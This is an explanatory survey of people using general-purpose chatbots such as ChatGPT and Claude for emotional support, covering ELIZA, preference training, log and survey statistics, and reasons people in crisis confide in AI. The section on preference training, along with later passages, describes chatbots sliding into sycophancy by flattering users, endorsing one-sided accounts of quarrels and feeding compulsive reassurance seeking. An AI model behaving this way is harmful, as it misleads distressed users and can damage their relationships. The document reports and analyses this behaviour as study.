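# Emotional Support from General-Purpose Chatbots and the Appeal of a Listener That Does Not Judge

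## What it means for a general-purpose chatbot to offer support

A general-purpose chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, is an assistant for many kinds of task. It runs on a large language model, a program that writes by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. People use these chatbots to draft emails, fix code and plan trips, but also tell them about bereavements, quarrels and panic attacks. The chatbots answer in sympathetic language, although their developers did not build them as counsellors. Researchers sometimes use the term "affective use" for turning to a chatbot for comfort, counselling, company or advice about relationships.

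### Assistants, companions and therapy bots

Developers design two other kinds of chatbot specifically for emotional purposes. Companion apps such as Replika and Character.AI offer a simulated relationship, often with a character whose name, looks and history the user can choose. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026), an evaluation of five such apps, limits the term to products marketed for this purpose and reports 337 active apps in July 2025, up from 16 in 2022. Therapy bots offer something closer to treatment. Woebot took users through material from cognitive behavioural therapy, Wysa combines conversation with structured exercises, and Therabot is a generative model that experts adapted for mental-health care.

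Researchers have run randomised trials of Woebot and Therabot, but the American Psychological Association's *APA Health Advisory on the Use of Generative AI Chatbots* (2025) warns against applying such results to general-purpose chatbots like ChatGPT. The studies that suggest benefits tested purpose-built tools, and research on general-purpose chatbots has so far used methods too weak for strong conclusions. Wright (2025), in *The Impact of GenAI on Digital Mental Health Medical Devices*, told a committee of the US Food and Drug Administration that the association knew of no AI chatbot, purpose-built or not, with the agency's clearance to treat a mental disorder.

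A person in distress can start talking to a general-purpose chatbot more easily than to a dedicated mental-health app. Someone who downloads an app such as Wysa has already decided to look for help with a mental-health problem. Varadarajan, Fishbein and colleagues (2026) point out in *I Just Don't Want to Be a Burden* that with a general assistant, disclosure can start in a tool the person already uses, without searching for a separate service. For example, a question about a cover letter can turn into a conversation about losing the last job.

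The three kinds overlap. Manoli, Pauketat and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Companionship*, surveyed 101 users of ChatGPT and 101 of Replika, all of whom spent more than three hours a week with their chatbot, and interviewed 30 heavy users. Some had made ChatGPT an emotional confidant, and some used Replika as a writing assistant, though a sample of heavy users can't show how common this is. According to *A Life of Its Own* (2026), companions and assistants also increasingly run on the same architecture, so a companion differs from an assistant in its relational purpose and the settings that serve it.

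Those settings do seem to affect how chatbots respond to distressed users. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) compared GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from 2025, with Character.AI and Replika by estimating how likely each was to give different kinds of reply to different kinds of message. When users asked for help directly, all three mostly gave practical support. When users disclosed inner distress, GPT-4.1 still tended to give practical support, and its probability of doing so was 0.25 higher than Character.AI's and 0.30 higher than Replika's. Replika mostly asked follow-up questions. GPT-4.1 is now several generations old, so the exact figures may not hold for current assistants.

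Sources classify chatbots differently. The American Psychological Association lists Character.AI beside ChatGPT because neither product claims to address mental health. This grouping makes sense for a regulator, who needs to know what a company has promised. It is less useful for understanding why people confide in these systems because, unlike most ChatGPT users, people who open Character.AI are looking for a character to talk to.

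### ELIZA and the therapist it imitated

People were confiding in a computer program in the 1960s, when Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, wrote ELIZA. The user typed a sentence on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed a reply. In his paper *ELIZA*, Weizenbaum (1966) explained fully how the program worked, hoping that its magic would "crumble away".

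Weizenbaum's program ELIZA scanned each sentence for keywords, picked the one with the highest rank, and tried the patterns that its script attached to that word. One of his examples is "It seems that you hate me". The pattern (0 YOU 0 ME), where each 0 stands for any number of words, splits this into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule drops the first part and puts the third into a stock phrase to produce "What makes you think I hate you". The same two rules would turn "you envy me" into "What makes you think I envy you", though the program contains no information about hatred or envy. When it found no keyword, it printed an empty remark such as "Please go on" or reused something the person had typed earlier.

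All of this was in a replaceable script, and Weizenbaum had scripts in Welsh and German as well as English. *ELIZA Reinterpreted* (2024) argues that he never set out to invent a chatbot, and Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025) argue that the popular picture of a simple pattern-matching therapist understates how sophisticated the platform was. But people remember the therapist script, DOCTOR. Weizenbaum chose the setting because a psychiatric interview lets one party pose as knowing almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking, and that assumption makes the patient feel heard.

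Weizenbaum's best-known story about the program, told in *Contextual Understanding by Computers* (1967), is about his secretary, who had watched him work on it for a long time and knew that it was a machine. She asked to try it, typed a few sentences, then said to him, "Would you mind leaving the room, please?" He took this as proof of how well the program kept up an illusion of understanding, and by 1976 he was writing of "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The story fits at least as well with her simply wanting no other person in the room. People also want privacy when they write in a diary, and nobody thinks they believe the diary understands them.

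The story of Weizenbaum's secretary is a single anecdote from Weizenbaum, who wrote ELIZA. Berry and Ciston (2024) show that later writers often treat the secretary and the "young lady" of his published sample conversation as the same person, and that archive versions of that conversation differ in wording from the printed one. Weizenbaum conceded that any continuity a reader finds in the sample is illusory, because every reply except the last responds only to the line just before it.

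The therapist whom DOCTOR imitated was a follower of Carl Rogers, the American psychologist who developed client-centred therapy. Rogerian therapists give little advice and few interpretations. They reflect what the client has told them and leave the direction to the client. Rogers thought that people change when the relationship has certain qualities, and in his own short summary, in *Client-Centered Therapy*, he begins with genuineness: the therapist puts up no professional front. Next comes "unconditional positive regard", a caring and nonjudgmental acceptance of the client. (The other quality on his usual list is empathic understanding.)

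"Unconditional" acceptance of a person doesn't require approving of everything they do. If a client admits to stealing from an employer, a Rogerian therapist may well think the theft was wrong, and doesn't have to pretend otherwise. But the therapist doesn't make the client's worth depend on whether the theft was wrong, so the client can look at it without first having to defend against contempt.

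ELIZA copied the phrasing of a Rogerian therapist without having the therapist's attitudes toward the client. This difference matters for any chatbot that people praise as nonjudgmental. A therapist who accepts a client could have thought less of them, whereas a program with no opinion of its user arguably offers the absence of a judge, although the two may feel much alike to the user.

### How a language model comes to write warmly

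ELIZA expressed sympathy using phrases that Weizenbaum had written into a script. ChatGPT generates its own phrases, which it learns to do through several stages of training.

Developers first give the model an enormous quantity of human writing and adjust its internal numbers until it predicts the next word well. *Large Language Models Produce Responses Perceived to be Empathic* (Lee, Suh and colleagues, 2024) notes that such a model can then handle many tasks it wasn't specifically trained for. Consoling someone is one of them, since human writing includes letters of condolence, advice columns and support forums. Human writing also includes a great deal of cruelty, so at this stage the model may continue a sad post with a kind reply or a cruel one. Developers therefore train it next on sample conversations in which an assistant answers politely and to the point.

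After that comes training on preferences, which probably does the most to set the tone. Raters read two answers to the same message and mark the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give every answer a score, r, in such a way that the scores predict the raters' choices. In the standard formula, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

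If two answers have equal scores, each is equally likely to be chosen, and if answer A scores one point higher, it is chosen about 73% of the time. Developers then adjust the chatbot so that its answers earn higher scores, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the earlier version. Some methods skip the separate reward model, and some use another AI system for part of the rating.

A chatbot can learn warmth from raters' preferences, even though the training formula contains no term for it. If raters tend to prefer answers that open with a kind sentence to ones that open with a numbered list, the chatbot will write more kind openings. It can learn to agree with users in the same way. A rater who sees only one side of a quarrel can't check it, and an answer that takes the user's side may be more pleasant to read. This is one route to sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with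 or flatter users beyond what the facts support. The American Psychological Association describes many chatbots as "designed to validate and agree", which suggests a deliberate choice. That may sometimes be the case, and the advisory does point to the commercial incentive to keep users engaged, but preference training can produce agreeable systems without anyone intending it.

A chatbot's tone can still be adjusted after release. When OpenAI withdrew its model GPT-4o in August 2025, users complained so widely that the company restored it for a time and, as Manoli and colleagues recount, worked to make its successor GPT-5 "warmer and friendlier". An instruction can also change the tone of a single reply. Lee and colleagues gave GPT-4 a post from a young woman whose favourite colleague had just been through a breakup, and asked for replies with very high and very low empathic understanding.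 The high-empathy reply began "I can sense the deep concern and care you have for your coworker", while the low-empathy reply began "Hey, breakups are tough, but she'll get over it".

### Which parts of empathy can text display?

Psychologists usually divide empathy into three components. Experience sharing, or affective empathy, means feeling some of what another person feels. Perspective-taking, or cognitive empathy, means working out how the situation looks to that person. Empathic concern means wanting to relieve the person's distress, which motivates people to help.

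Text can carry signs of all three, but some signs are stronger evidence than others. The evidence is strongest for perspective-taking. If a man writes four rambling paragraphs about his father's funeral and the reply points out that he is angrier at his brother than he is sad, he can check that against what he knows of himself. An accurate restatement is most of the perspective-taking he could ask for, whoever or whatever wrote it. Text can show concern only partly. A reply can give real help, such as useful advice or a helpline number, whatever the motive behind it. But it can't replace someone bringing food or sitting with him in a waiting room, and it doesn't show that the sender wanted to help. Text can only claim a shared feeling, because someone close to tears and someone whose mind is elsewhere can both write "I'm so sorry to hear that."

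When a person writes a supportive message, readers assume that a feeling probably lies behind it. Lee and colleagues reject that assumption for AI, which they believe neither has empathy nor can have it. They instead study perceived empathy, which is how far a reader feels that a reply shows understanding, shared feeling or care. Others dispute whether empathy requires feeling. Most experiments on chatbots measure perceived empathy, so a high score reflects readers' impressions and does not establish what, if anything, went on in the model.

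### Validation, reappraisal and endorsement

Replies that feel supportive can do quite different things. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot that her sister missed her birthday dinner and didn't call, and adds that the sister has always been selfish.

The chatbot might reply that it hurts when someone you were counting on doesn't turn up. This is validation, which treats her anger as understandable without judging her sister's character. Or it might recall her saying that her sister has just started night shifts, and ask whether her sister could have lost track of the date. This is reappraisal, an attempt to change how she feels by helping her see the event differently. Or it might tell her that her sister behaved selfishly and that she deserves better. This is endorsement, which accepts both her explanation of what happened and her moral judgment of her sister, who isn't there to answer.

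A chatbot can safely validate the angry woman's feelings with little evidence, because she is the authority on whether she is hurt. Endorsing her account of her sister requires facts that the chatbot doesn't have. Reappraisal is also risky, since the sister may really be careless, and a generous explanation offered too early can sound like taking the sister's side. In Rogers's terms, a listener can accept the woman completely without accepting her account of her sister.

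A single sentence can both validate and endorse. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* (Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) sorts supportive language into ten "tactics", such as paraphrasing, advising or asking a question. The list includes validation and reappraisal but has no separate category for endorsement, and one of the paper's examples of validation is "You're not overreacting". Said to the woman in the example, that is partly a judgment of the sister, because whether the woman is overreacting depends on what the sister did and why. A model that has learned to validate freely could therefore also endorse a good deal, though how often this happens needs to be measured.

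### Two senses of "shallow"

Critics often call a chatbot's support shallow. They may mean that the reply restates the problem, offers comfort and moves to advice without finding out anything more, or that the chatbot doesn't feel the concern it expresses.

Exploring someone's experience and feeling something for them can easily occur separately. A friend who hears about the birthday, winces and says "That's awful, come over" may feel a great deal without having asked anything. ELIZA kept asking questions even though it had no feelings.

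Exploration and feeling also call for different evidence. Anyone can look for exploration in the text, though how much they find depends on the setting. Gueorguieva and colleagues found that models rarely asked questions, but they were writing single replies to Reddit posts under a 150-word limit. In the conversations that *When Chatbots Accommodate* examined, follow-up questions were GPT-4.1's usual second choice after practical support. Developers could presumably train or instruct a model to ask more. But changing the wording would not give a model feelings it lacked, and counting its questions would not show whether it had any.

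## How often people bring emotional problems to Claude and ChatGPT

Estimates of affective use range from under 3% to nearly a third. The low and high figures can both be right, because the low ones mostly come from companies, which count conversations or messages in their logs, while the high ones come from surveys, which count people.

### Anthropic's count of Claude conversations

Anthropic, which develops Claude, published one of the most detailed log studies, *How people use Claude for support, advice, and companionship*, in June 2025. Researchers randomly sampled about 4.5 million conversations from free and Pro accounts over two weeks that April. They analysed the conversations with Clio, a tool that Tamkin, McCain and colleagues describe in *Clio* (2024) and that lets staff study chats without having to read them.

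Clio has a language model answer a set question about each conversation, such as its topic, while leaving out names and other private details. It converts each answer into a list of numbers and groups answers whose numbers are similar. A model writes a title and a short summary for each group, and analysts see only those. Clio discards any group that comes from too few accounts, and a final automated check removes summaries that still contain private information. Tamkin and colleagues tested the tool on 19,476 invented transcripts whose topics they knew, and it sorted 94% of them correctly. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no private information in the final groups. The researchers could not formally guarantee privacy, so they offer this audit as evidence that the method works.

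To find the affective conversations, Anthropic first removed those in which people mainly wanted content such as a blog post, a cover letter or a short story. A small Claude model then sorted the rest into coaching, counselling, interpersonal advice, companionship, romantic roleplay, sexual roleplay or none of these. Roleplay counted only if the user had sent at least four messages. This left 131,484 conversations, or 2.9% of the original sample. Most were interpersonal advice or coaching. Companionship and roleplay together made up less than 0.5% of all conversations, and romantic and sexual roleplay less than 0.1%. Anthropic attributes the low share of romantic and sexual roleplay to training Claude to discourage it.

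Classification errors mean that the true share could easily be two or four per cent instead of 2.9%, but they are too small to raise it to a quarter. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to "How People Use Claude for Support, Advice, and Companionship"* (2025), human raters agreed with the model on the type of conversation 84.3% of the time, in a set of 100 chats that users had chosen to share. Claude also flagged conversations of any type that seemed emotionally important to the user, and 86% of these fell into one of the six affective categories. The other 14% often involved medical questions, dreams or poems, which Anthropic had deliberately left out. Some conversations were also counted by mistake. The counselling group included people drafting clinical documents, although the instructions excluded professional paperwork about therapy.

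Changing the definition changes the figure more. Anthropic's *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examined conversations from March and April 2026, one from each of roughly 639,000 users, and found that in about 6% people asked what they should do in their own lives. This new category includes questions about medication, job offers and credit card debt that may involve little emotion, so the result doesn't show that affective use doubled in a year. Relationships accounted for 12% of the guidance conversations, or about 0.7% of the whole sample.

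### What people talked about, and how often Claude resisted

In the 2025 study, people who wanted interpersonal advice were often going through a change, such as a new job or a difficult stretch in a romantic relationship. Coaching conversations ranged from job-search strategy to questions about consciousness and the meaning of life. People who came for counselling brought anxiety, chronic symptoms and stress at work. Those who wanted companionship tended to describe persistent loneliness, existential dread or trouble forming connections. Anthropic noticed that long coaching or counselling conversations occasionally turned into companionship.

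Claude pushed back in fewer than 10% of the supportive conversations, meaning that it refused a request or challenged something the user said, such as a harsh remark about themselves. It usually did so for safety reasons, for example when someone asked for advice on dangerous weight loss or expressed an intention to harm themselves. Claude also pushed back when people asked for a diagnosis or for professional therapy.

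A low rate of pushback is hard to interpret without knowing how many conversations called for it. A rate of 10% might be about right if nine people in ten asked for something sensible, but far too low if half of them described a quarrel unfairly. Anthropic thinks people may talk more freely when they don't expect resistance, but may also get used to a kind of support that human relationships rarely provide.

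### Why a happier last message is not a lasting benefit

Anthropic also checked whether people sounded better or worse as a conversation went on. In conversations with at least six user messages, a model rated the first three and last three of those messages on a five-point scale from −1 (very negative) to +1 (very positive). On average, the rating rose slightly in coaching, counselling, companionship and interpersonal advice conversations. The most common result was no change, and large changes in either direction were rare.

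People asking for help often start with the problem and end with thanks, which could produce this rise by itself. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that people may describe their trouble in the early messages and then discuss it in more neutral language. The study also had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the same people would have calmed down after half an hour of walking or writing in a diary. The analysis didn't include anyone who gave up in irritation after two messages.

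For these ratings, Anthropic told the model to consider only the feeling expressed, not the subject, so a message about feeling peace at the thought of death would count as positive. A bad answer can also make a user more cheerful. The woman whose sister missed her birthday dinner might well feel better by the end of the conversation if the chatbot agreed that her sister was selfish, but then get along worse with her sister that week.

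Anthropic concludes more narrowly that the absence of clear downward spirals is reassuring. That seems fair for typical conversations but less so for rare ones, because the researchers did not study extreme patterns of use or the reinforcement of delusions, and did not follow anyone from one conversation to the next.

### OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT

In *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (Phang, Lampe and colleagues, 2025), a team from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab did follow individuals. They ran automated classifiers over more than 3 million conversations and held a separate 28-day trial. The classifiers first screened for broad themes such as loneliness, vulnerability or dependence. If one appeared, narrower classifiers checked for particular signs, such as a user seeking support or the chatbot using a pet name.

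The team concentrated on people who used ChatGPT's voice mode, especially about 6,000 of its heaviest English-speaking users. Even in this group, most people rarely triggered most of the classifiers, often in fewer than 1% of their conversations. The top tenth triggered them regularly, and a few people did so in more than half of their conversations. The average is therefore a poor guide to the typical user, because most people are well below it and a few are far above.

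The choice of voice users also affects the results, because in a preliminary set of 398,707 conversations, most classifiers were triggered three to ten times as often in voice as in text. Phang and colleagues therefore say more about how unevenly affective use is spread than about its share of all ChatGPT use.

OpenAI's broader classification of ChatGPT messages by topic is a better source for that share. *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*, a United Nations University article, reports that 1.9% of messages concern relationships and personal reflection, and 0.4% concern games or role-play. The 1.9% is close to Anthropic's 2.9%, but Anthropic's figure is a share of conversations rather than messages, so a long emotional conversation counts once in Anthropic's figure and many times in OpenAI's.

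OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) gives estimates for much more serious situations. About 0.15% of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week are estimated to have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.05% of messages to contain explicit or implicit signs of suicidal thoughts or intent. OpenAI also estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, and 0.07% show possible signs of psychosis or mania. Some people belong to more than one of these groups. ChatGPT has roughly 800 million weekly users, so 0.15% is about 1.2 million people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*.

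OpenAI warns that small differences in measurement can greatly change estimates of such rare events. Suppose 15 of every 10,000 users show these signs and a classifier finds all 15. If it also wrongly flags one in every thousand of the other users, it adds about 10 people, and the estimate rises from 0.15% to about 0.25%. A classifier can also make the estimate too low by missing people who only hint at what they mean or don't mention it.

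The weekly figure also doesn't measure how many people are affected over a year. If the same people showed these signs every week, the yearly share would still be 0.15%. If a completely new group did so each week, it would be nearly 8% (52 × 0.15%). The actual yearly share must be somewhere between the two.

### Why surveys give much higher figures

Survey researchers usually ask whether a person has used AI for support, either ever or within some period. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (Shi, Fang and colleagues, 2026) cites a nationally representative US survey in which around 25% of users had turned to AI for emotional support. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 26.7% of survey respondents had used ChatGPT for mental health support.

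Newer surveys report both higher and much lower rates. The Hebrew article *47% of AI Users Reporting Severe Distress Turned to It for Support* (Avi Blizovsky, 2026) covers an Israeli study of 584 AI users. It reports that 29.3% of them had turned to AI at least once for emotional support or help with coping, as had 47% of those in severe distress. Gawel (2026), in *One-third of users employ AI for mental health support*, describes the respondents as adults who used generative AI, so these percentages do not apply to all Israelis.

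In England, by contrast, researchers surveyed more than 24,000 secondary school students and found that only 2.7% used chatbots for mental health support (Dolan, 2026, *Few teens use AI chatbots for mental health support*). That is a share of all students, whether or not they use chatbots. The wording probably matters too, because a fifteen-year-old who asks ChatGPT what to do about a falling-out with a friend may not think of that as "mental health support", while an adult could reasonably count the same conversation as help with coping.

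Nearly all the English students who used chatbots this way also got help elsewhere. In Anthropic's 2026 sample of people seeking guidance, only 22% mentioned another source of support, but more may have had one, since people have little reason to tell a chatbot who else they have talked to.

The gap between a quarter of users and 3% of conversations is mostly arithmetic. Suppose that 1,000 people each have 200 conversations a year with a chatbot, or about four a week. A quarter of them, 250 people, each have four conversations about something painful. A survey would report that 25% of users turn to AI for support. The logs would contain 1,000 such conversations out of 200,000, which is 0.5%. In general,

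share of conversations = p × k / n

where p is the share of users who ever seek support, k is the number of supportive conversations each of them has in a year, and n is the number of conversations an average user has in a year.

If 25% of users seek support and each user has 200 conversations a year, those who seek support would need to average about 23 supportive conversations a year, or roughly two a month, to reach Anthropic's 2.9%. But the findings of Phang and colleagues suggest that these conversations aren't spread evenly. Suppose that, among 1,000 users, 200 had four supportive conversations each and 50 had a hundred each. The total would be 5,800, which is also 2.9% of all conversations. The typical person who seeks support would then do so only a few times a year, and one user in twenty would account for most of the emotional conversations.

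The same gap appears within a single dataset in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (Karnam, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2026), which studied ChatGPT histories donated by 300 regular users in the United States and four European countries. By mid-2025, nearly 70% of participants treated ChatGPT as a companion at least once in a given month, but companion use made up only 9.1% of the average participant's turns (a turn is one message and its reply). The study defined companion use broadly, and more of it was roleplay than mental health.

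Counting anyone who does something at least once also magnifies labelling errors. Participants averaged roughly 117 turns a month. If the labelling model wrongly marked just 1% of turns as companionship, a person with 117 ordinary turns would have a 69% chance of at least one false mark (1 − 0.99^117). The real error rate could be higher or lower than 1%, so the 70% is much less reliable than it looks. Surveys avoid this problem but depend on what people remember and are willing to admit.

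### How support begins inside a task

A person may get emotional support from a chatbot without setting out to. Suppose a man asks a chatbot to make an email to a colleague sound less angry. The chatbot softens the email and says it must be frustrating when someone else takes credit for his work. He replies that it has happened three times this year and that he has started to dread Mondays. The chatbot responds to that too, and the email is no longer the main subject.

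Shi and colleagues argue that this is a common way for support to begin. They compare it to a friendship at work, where two people first collaborate and only later share something personal. Someone drafting an apology may reveal guilt about a fight with a partner, and a patient preparing questions for a doctor may reveal fear. They also cite an analysis of an online community for people with AI companions, many of whom had not set out to find one. But people who join such a community already consider the relationship important, so the analysis can't show how often help with a task like drafting an email leads to emotional support.

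Ordinary chats provide more direct evidence. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, whom they recruited through a website for paid online tasks. One author read 400 conversations that a classifier had labelled as expressive, meaning the user mainly shared feelings, statements or reflections. Nearly all of them also contained a request. One user in India described a long-distance relationship at length and then asked whether the age gap was acceptable there. A Nigerian user asked what to do about an online seller who had stopped replying after receiving a large payment from them.

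These examples support part of the argument by Shi and colleagues, because they show that people combine emotion with practical requests and that the personal details are often what the request is about. They don't show people starting with a task and gradually turning to their emotions. The user in India told the story before asking the question, perhaps because the answer would have been useless without the story.

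Expressive conversations seem to become more common as people gain experience. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella found that the expressive share rose by 13.7 percentage points between users' first three active months and their last three. By the end of the period, their classifier labeled roughly a fifth of conversations in each country as expressive. That is certainly too high as a measure of emotional talk, because a human check found that only 35% of the conversations labeled expressive deserved the label. Correcting for this would reduce a fifth to about 7%, before adding any expressive conversations the classifier missed.

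The rise has at least two possible explanations, which Karnam and colleagues can't separate. People may learn that a chatbot gives better answers when they tell it more about themselves, or chatbots may have changed in ways that prompt people to share more. The researchers found some support for the second explanation. The share of conversations in which participants took up at least one suggestion or question from ChatGPT grew from about 11% to almost 50%. When a chatbot ends its reply with a question, the user has an easy way to keep talking.

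Logs and surveys can miss conversations like his. Anthropic's first filter removed chats whose main purpose was to produce content, including work documents, so it may have discarded some in which a person began to vent halfway through. The later check for emotionally important conversations covered only chats that had passed this filter, so it could not recover them. A survey might miss him because he could truthfully answer that he uses AI for email. Developers face a similar problem when they test for safety. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella warn that systems which handle emotional support and practical tasks separately will overlook conversations that involve both.

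## Why people in crisis turned to a chatbot

In *Seeking Late Night Life Lines*, Ajmani, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) asked people who had turned to AI in a mental health crisis why they did so instead of phoning a friend. Counts of emotional conversations can't answer that question. A crisis here means an overwhelming emotional state in which a person's usual ways of coping stop working. Four of the participants were actively thinking about suicide at the time. More often the crisis began with a fight, a loss or the worsening of a condition such as depression.

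### Fifty-three written accounts

The researchers collected accounts from 53 US adults in May and June 2025. Each respondent described what set off the occasion they remembered best, why they chose AI, what they wanted from it and what they did afterwards. About two-thirds had used ChatGPT. To protect privacy, the researchers didn't ask for the chats themselves, so they know about the replies only from respondents' memories. They also interviewed 16 mental health experts. Six were clinicians, and ten were advocates for groups such as students, rural residents or people with obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD).

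Recruitment probably favoured people who had liked the experience. Mental Health America, a US non-profit, advertised the survey on its website and in its newsletter, and 79% of respondents were satisfied with the conversation they described. Someone who tried a chatbot once and got nothing from it has little reason to spend 45 minutes writing about it, even for a $50 gift card. People who were badly harmed by a conversation may have been unable to take part. The accounts are therefore much better evidence of what attracted people than of how often chatbots help.

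The most common reasons for choosing AI were fear of judgement (33%), having no professional or peer within reach (32%) and fear of being a burden (26%). Each person in the sample of 53 accounts for almost two percentage points, so judgement and access are effectively tied. Lack of access includes people who had a regular therapist but couldn't reach one at that hour. One clinician pointed out that crises can happen outside office hours. Another respondent chose ChatGPT because it "took the least amount of effort".

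A lack of people to turn to can't fully explain why respondents used a chatbot. Only 7.5% had never tried turning to friends in a crisis, and 15.1% had never tried their family. Respondents generally rated both as fairly available, yet they chose a chatbot on the occasion they described.

### An idealised listener

Ajmani and colleagues explain this choice by calling AI an "idealized resource". They argue that respondents wanted a listener who is available at any hour, doesn't judge and can't be worn out, which no person can fully be. One respondent wanted to talk to something that "doesn't have to hold a burden". An advocate said that a chatbot won't keep bringing up its own experiences and is "basically listening 100%".

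How people used the chatbot fits this account. The largest group, 44%, used it to vent, and some compared it to a journal. Someone who is venting mostly needs the listener to stay, which even a kind friend may find hard after an hour. Another 19% asked for advice, such as how to word a difficult message, and 11% wanted facts about symptoms.

An idealised listener is especially appealing when the trouble is with another person, as it was for 40% of respondents. One, whose only support was a boyfriend, said, "It was him I was having problems with, so I turned to AI". Telling other people can also be awkward. A woman who tells her mother that her husband has been unfaithful may forgive him long before her mother does, and a mutual friend may feel pushed to take sides. A chatbot has no stake in the marriage, although it has only her side of the story.

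Chatbots have some of these ideal qualities more fully than others. A chatbot is available at three in the morning and doesn't get tired. Its attention is less reliable. One participant in the survey by Varadarajan and colleagues felt worse when ChatGPT forgot what they had told it. Privacy is doubtful too. In *Generative Confidants*, Volpato, Stumpf and DeBruine (2026) used two weeks of diaries, saved chats and interviews to study 24 people who turned at least weekly to ChatGPT, Claude or similar systems for emotional support. Seventeen valued feeling safe from judgement or gossip. One of them liked that AI "can't form opinions about you", but expected the company to use the data in unwelcome ways.

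People who turn to a chatbot to avoid judgement may also fear being judged for using one. Thirteen of the 24 participants described stigma or conflict over using AI for support, and one felt "kind of stupid speaking to a robot about your feelings". A respondent to Ajmani and colleagues used Character.AI to get out of bed on bad days but found this too embarrassing to admit. These accounts show only that people give the lack of judgement as a reason for confiding in a machine. Experiments are needed to test whether it actually leads them to reveal more.

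### Sparing other people

Varadarajan and colleagues studied a larger group and found that the wish not to be a burden was even more prominent. They first coded 230 Reddit posts about AI use and mental distress. The coders often disagreed about how to classify a passage, so the researchers used the categories to guide their survey questions rather than to count anything. They then surveyed 202 US adults who had used AI for emotional support and had experienced suicidal thoughts, self-injury, inpatient care or symptoms of a diagnosed condition in the past year.

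Most of these people already had help, with 71.3% in therapy, on psychiatric medication or both. When they ticked their reasons for using AI, 62.4% said they didn't want to burden or worry someone, and 53.0% said they worried about being judged or misunderstood. Not wanting to burden or worry someone was also the most common main reason, although only 17.8% chose it. About 30% said professional help cost too much, and a similar share said it wasn't available soon enough. Varadarajan and colleagues conclude that chatbots may fill a "disclosure gap" as well as a gap in access to care.

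That conclusion needs qualifying. Participants who qualified for the study through a diagnosed condition had already seen a professional at some point, so the high share in care partly reflects who was eligible. Interpersonal reasons were the most important for 49.0% of participants, compared with 18.8% for problems of access, but the list offered four interpersonal reasons and only two about access, which works out to about 12% and 9% per option. Ajmani and colleagues would probably have counted one of the four, that no trusted person was available at that moment, as a lack of access. Twice as many people ticked burden as ticked cost, and that result is more robust because it doesn't depend on how the reasons are grouped.

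When given a list, people tick reasons they might never think to write down, so the difference between 62.4% here and 26% in the written accounts doesn't show that one group cared more about burdening others.

Teenagers described the same wish to spare others. In *Navigating self-injury in a digital world*, Ramirez, Barnas and colleagues (2026) interviewed 21 people aged 14 to 18 who had injured themselves in the past month. Ajmani and colleagues had left out this age group for ethical reasons. One teenager said you can "rant guilt free to a bot because you're not being annoying". The teenagers also worried about what would happen after they told someone, since a therapist may have to inform a minor's parents about self-injury. Among the adults Varadarajan and colleagues surveyed, 21.3% feared the consequences of telling a professional.

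According to the interpersonal theory of suicide, people come to want to die partly because they believe others would be better off without them, which psychologists call perceived burdensomeness. Not wanting to burden a sister by waking her at midnight is much milder, and often just considerate. Varadarajan and colleagues didn't measure perceived burdensomeness, so their survey can't show that it drives people to chatbots.

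Experiments by the psychologists Xuan Zhao and Nicholas Epley suggest how using a chatbot could keep alive the worry about burdening others. People who needed help underestimated how willing others were to give it and how good the helpers would feel afterwards. Someone who always takes their late-night problems to ChatGPT never finds out that their sister would have been glad to be asked. Researchers have not yet tested this with chatbot users over time, but one 21-year-old in the survey described something similar, having "pushed people away with the excuse of not wanting to burden them".

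### Replies that users can reshape

Users can also adjust how a chatbot responds to them, which they would hardly try with a friend. Seventeen participants in the study by Volpato and colleagues had learned to shape the chatbot's replies by adding background, correcting it or rewriting their instructions. One wrote in a diary that the replies left them feeling unseen, and blamed the prompt. After changing it, they reported in the next entry that they felt "more seen". Another trusted the chatbot because "I have trained it to respond how I want it to respond".

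Huang, Stodolska and Sultana (2026), in *Emotional Support with Conversational AI*, found similar behaviour in about 5,400 Reddit posts and their comments. They write that users configure support by "prompting, reloading, and steering responses", where reloading means asking for a different reply to the same message. One user whose chats had begun to interfere with work made a favourite character an "accountability partner" by telling it to send them back to their job. Four of the 11 communities in the study were about companion apps or AI partners, where rewriting a character's lines is part of the fun, so reloading may be less common among people who ask ChatGPT about a breakup. The diaries are better evidence that people steer general-purpose chatbots.

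If a chatbot says you were too hard on your brother, you can have it answer afresh until it gives a gentler verdict. You could argue with a friend who said the same thing, but you couldn't make them start over. Users can also ask a chatbot to disagree with them, and some of Volpato's participants considered it their own responsibility to do so, though that is a lot to expect of someone in the middle of a panic attack.

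An endless supply of fresh answers is particularly risky for people who compulsively seek reassurance. An expert who runs an OCD support group told Ajmani and colleagues that a frightening thought makes anxiety spike, the person looks for reassurance, and the relief makes them more likely to seek it the next time. The expert suggested that a more helpful reply might be that it's OK not to know.

Advising someone to sit with uncertainty depends heavily on knowing the person. One respondent with health anxiety asked ChatGPT why their heart rate had reached 200 for the first time, and when they should go to hospital. Telling them to sit with the uncertainty could have been dangerous. Someone who has a normal heart rate, has had several medical checks and has asked the same question 20 times that week might well be acting on a compulsion. A chatbot that can't see the earlier conversations has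 little way of telling the two apart.

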